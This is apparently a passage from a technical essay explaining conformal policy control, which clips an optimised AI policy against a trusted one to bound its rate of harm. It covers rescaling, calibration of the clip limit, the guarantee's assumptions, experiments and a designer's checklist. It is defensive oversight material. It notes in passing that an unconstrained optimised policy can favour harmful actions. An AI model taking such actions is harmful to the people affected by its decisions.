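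Prompting a language model also selects which texts it is likely to produce. RyanCarey (2021) points out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that a language model can be seen as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written the prompt. If people write a given prompt in one text out of a billion, then using it can make a text a billion times as likely as it is in human writing. The model's safety record on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence about its answers to a strange one. Designers of a deployed system should include the prompt it will use in the trusted policy, and measure the policy's rate of harm with that prompt in place.

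### Clipping and rescaling

Once designers know how often the trusted policy causes harm, the simplest way to choose a cap is to divide the rate of harm they can tolerate by that rate. If they can tolerate harm in 5% of decisions and the trusted policy causes it in 0.1%, the cap is 50. This assumes the worst case, in which the new policy makes every harmful action as likely as the cap allows. A policy that learned mostly harmless improvements could safely have a higher cap.

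Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the cap from data instead. Their method needs a trusted policy π₀, an optimised policy π, and a record of the trusted policy's decisions with the loss from each. It clips the optimised policy so that no action has more than β times its trusted probability, then rescales the result to sum to one:

$$\pi_\beta(a)=\frac{\min\bigl(\pi(a),\,\beta\,\pi_0(a)\bigr)}{\psi(\beta)},\qquad \psi(\beta)=\sum_a\min\bigl(\pi(a),\,\beta\,\pi_0(a)\bigr)$$

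Here β is a limit on a ratio, not the strength of a KL penalty. The result is the trusted policy when β is so small that every action hits its limit, and the optimised policy when β is so large that no action does.

Rescaling the clipped probabilities to sum to 1 can push an action back above the bound. Suppose the optimised policy in the three-action example takes the ordinary action with probability 0.05, the good one with 0.05 and the harmful one with 0.9. Clipping at β = 10 leaves the first two unchanged and cuts the harmful action to 0.01, which is 10 times its trusted probability of 0.001. The three probabilities now sum to 0.11, so rescaling divides each by 0.11. This raises the harmful action to about 0.091, or 91 times its trusted probability.

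The largest ratio that the finished policy allows is β/ψ(β), so it is large whenever clipping has removed most of the optimised policy.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Harmful | Ratio on the harmful action | True value, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 5 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 9.9 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9.1% | 91 | −0.45 |
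| No limit | 5% | 5% | 90% | 900 | −17.85 |

A designer who wants a true ratio cap of 10 in this case has to set β to about 1.

Programs usually rescale without computing ψ, by drawing an action from the optimised policy, accepting it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π), and redrawing until one is accepted. A program can instead fall back on a single draw from the trusted policy after the first rejection. This keeps every ratio at or below β + 1, because the fallback adds at most π₀ to an action's probability. With β = 10 in the example, the program with the fallback takes the harmful action 1.1% of the time, but it also takes 89% of its decisions from the trusted policy and so loses most of what the optimised policy has learned.

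Redrawing also takes time. At β = 0.5, the program accepts one in ten draws from the optimised policy. It can instead draw from the trusted policy and accept each action with probability min(1, π/(βπ₀)), and here it accepts one in five. As β grows, drawing from the optimised policy usually becomes faster.

### Raising the limit from the safe end

To choose β, the program starts with the smallest value and raises it step by step. At each step it estimates the risk of the clipped and rescaled policy from the trusted policy's record. In the first round, the estimate is

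$$\hat R(\beta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}},\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_\beta(a_i)}{\pi_0(a_i)}$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss from recorded decision i and B is the largest possible loss. The extra term stands for the next decision, which nobody has seen yet. It assumes the worst possible loss and gives it the largest weight found in a fresh sample of actions from the optimised policy. The program stops when the estimate exceeds the tolerance α, and keeps the last β that passed.

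Suppose the record contains 900 ordinary decisions, 99 good ones and one harmful one. The loss is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and the tolerance is 5%. Once β exceeds about 0.5, the estimate is 2β/(100 + 2β), which reaches 5% at β = 2.6. The finished policy takes the harmful action 2.6% of the time. If the record contains no harmful decision, the worst-case term still stops the search at β = 5.3, and the policy takes the harmful action 5.0% of the time. The rate averages about 3% over all the records the trusted policy might produce.

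The weights must be calculated from the rescaled policy. At β = 10, using the clipped probabilities before rescaling would give the harmful decision a weight of 10 and an estimated risk of 10 × 0.001, or 1%, but the deployed policy would make that decision 9.1% of the time. In the first round, dividing by the sum of the weights, as the formula above does, corrects this error because ψ cancels. In later rounds, the record also contains decisions by earlier clipped policies, each with its own ψ. The denominator of each weight is then a mixture of those policies, and calculating it correctly requires every ψ.

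As β grows, the estimated risk can rise above the tolerance and then fall back below it, partly by chance. A designer who tried every β and took the largest one that passed would tend to pick one whose risk was underestimated by chance, which is the optimizer's curse again. A search that starts from the smallest, safest β and stops at the first failure accepts a β only if every smaller one tried has also passed.

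### What the guarantee needs

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next decision is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

The stability term ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration decision replaces another. With a tolerance of 5% and a maximum loss of 1, an ε of 0.02 weakens the guarantee to 6.9%. Stability of β is enough because the clipped policy changes smoothly with β. If β changes by 10%, no action's probability changes by a factor of more than 1.1. Rare harms can make β unstable. In the example, replacing one ordinary decision with a harmful one halves β from 5.3 to 2.6.

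The theorem makes no assumption about how the optimised policy was trained, so a designer can apply it to somebody else's model. It does require these conditions:

- The trusted policy's own expected loss is no more than α.
- Every loss lies between 0 and B.
- The policies give positive probability to the same actions. Mixing a little of the trusted policy into the optimised one ensures this in one direction, at least.
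- Some β passes the test. A designer can check this by trying the smallest one.
- The situations that arise in use follow the same distribution as those in the record.

The proof also uses exact weights, which involve a sum over every possible ordering of the data. The working algorithm instead treats all past decisions as draws from one mixture of the earlier policies, and finds the worst-case weight by sampling. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover the working algorithm, so the evidence for it has to come partly from experiments.

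### The experiments

The first experiment controlled false statements in medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Another model had split each answer into claims, and the program removed those whose confidence score fell below a threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, which doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. If one of ten remaining claims is false, the share is 10%, but if a stricter threshold removes five of the true ones, the share rises to 20%. Searching from the safe end kept the average share at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%, and it retained at least as many true claims as the two rival methods, often many more. The experiment supports only the search procedure, because the threshold filtered finished answers and did not clip a policy.

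The second experiment did clip a policy, a program that chose which records to label next to train a predictor, on data about robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The program preferred records the predictor was uncertain about, and Prinster and colleagues had made unusual records mostly off limits. Their method held violations to the 20% tolerance while the predictor's error fell, in some cases lower than without any limit. They attribute this to more efficient use of samples, but they also gave forbidden records noisier labels, which favours a policy that avoids them.

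In the third and hardest, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task modelled on protein design, where certain neighbouring pairs of symbols make a sequence infeasible and therefore worthless. The trusted policy had learned from a genetic algorithm's successful changes. A method known to produce many infeasible sequences then improved it round by round by training it on preferences between sequences. Without control, more than 80% of the proposals became infeasible. The clipped policies stayed close to their chosen tolerances and still improved. Those with tolerances above 60% did slightly better than the uncontrolled policy, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations.

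In another test, on a two-dimensional search problem, the method kept violations below a 40% tolerance at three levels of randomness. A standard method for constrained search exceeded the tolerance at all three, and the clipped version found solutions that were as good or better.

These results make a good case for clipping when a violation only wastes an experiment. A tolerance of 60% would be far too high if a violation would bankrupt a firm, and every test that clipped a policy used a tolerance of at least 20%. At a tolerance of one in 10,000, the calibration record would contain few harms or none, and the experiments don't show how well the approximate weights would work at that level.

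The method also differs from Laidlaw and colleagues' formula, which derives a penalty's strength from the proxy's correlation with true reward. Clipping needs no proxy reward, but someone has to label the harm in each recorded decision. If the tolerance changes, only β has to change, and neither policy needs retraining.

### A checklist

1. Measure harm on the policy that the bound refers to. If that policy is a model of careful people, the people's own record isn't enough. Test the model's outputs, with the real prompt, in situations its training data didn't cover.

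2. Compute the largest ratio after rescaling. For text, compute it over the whole response, and for an agent whose actions build on each other, over the whole task.

3. Derive the tolerance from the size of the harm. In the example with H = 20, the clipped policy is worth less than the trusted one once it does harm in more than about 2% of decisions. A tolerance of 5% is too loose there, however reliably a program enforces it.

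4. Check that the record is long enough. Even with no recorded harm, the estimate for the trusted policy is B/(n + 1) after n decisions. A record of 1,000 decisions with a maximum loss of 1 therefore can't support a tolerance below about 0.1%.

5. Allow for rare harms that are missing from the record. A policy that does harm in 0.3% of decisions has a 5% chance of producing 1,000 clean ones, and a ratio of 50 could turn that 0.3% into 15%. The worst-case term guards against this only if the fresh sample contains the actions with the largest weights, and only if B covers the worst that can happen.

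6. Recalibrate when the situations change. Suppose a medical system errs on 1% of routine questions and 41% of unusual ones, and unusual questions make up a tenth of the total. The average is 5%. If their share rises to three tenths, the average becomes 13%, although the policy hasn't changed. Prinster and colleagues recommend statistical monitoring to detect such shifts.

7. Look behind the average. The same system meets a tolerance of 5% while failing two in five of the people with unusual questions. Calibrating each group separately helps if each has enough data. The guarantee also averages over calibration records, so an unlucky record can produce a policy that exceeds the tolerance. Where that is unacceptable, Seldonian algorithms, a family of methods that Thomas and colleagues described in 2019, return a policy only if it meets the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%. They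 are more conservative, and they can't make somebody else's unsafe policy safe by clipping it.

8. Test the stability of β by repeating the calibration with single decisions left out, starting with the harmful ones. If β doubles when one decision disappears, collect more data before relying on it.
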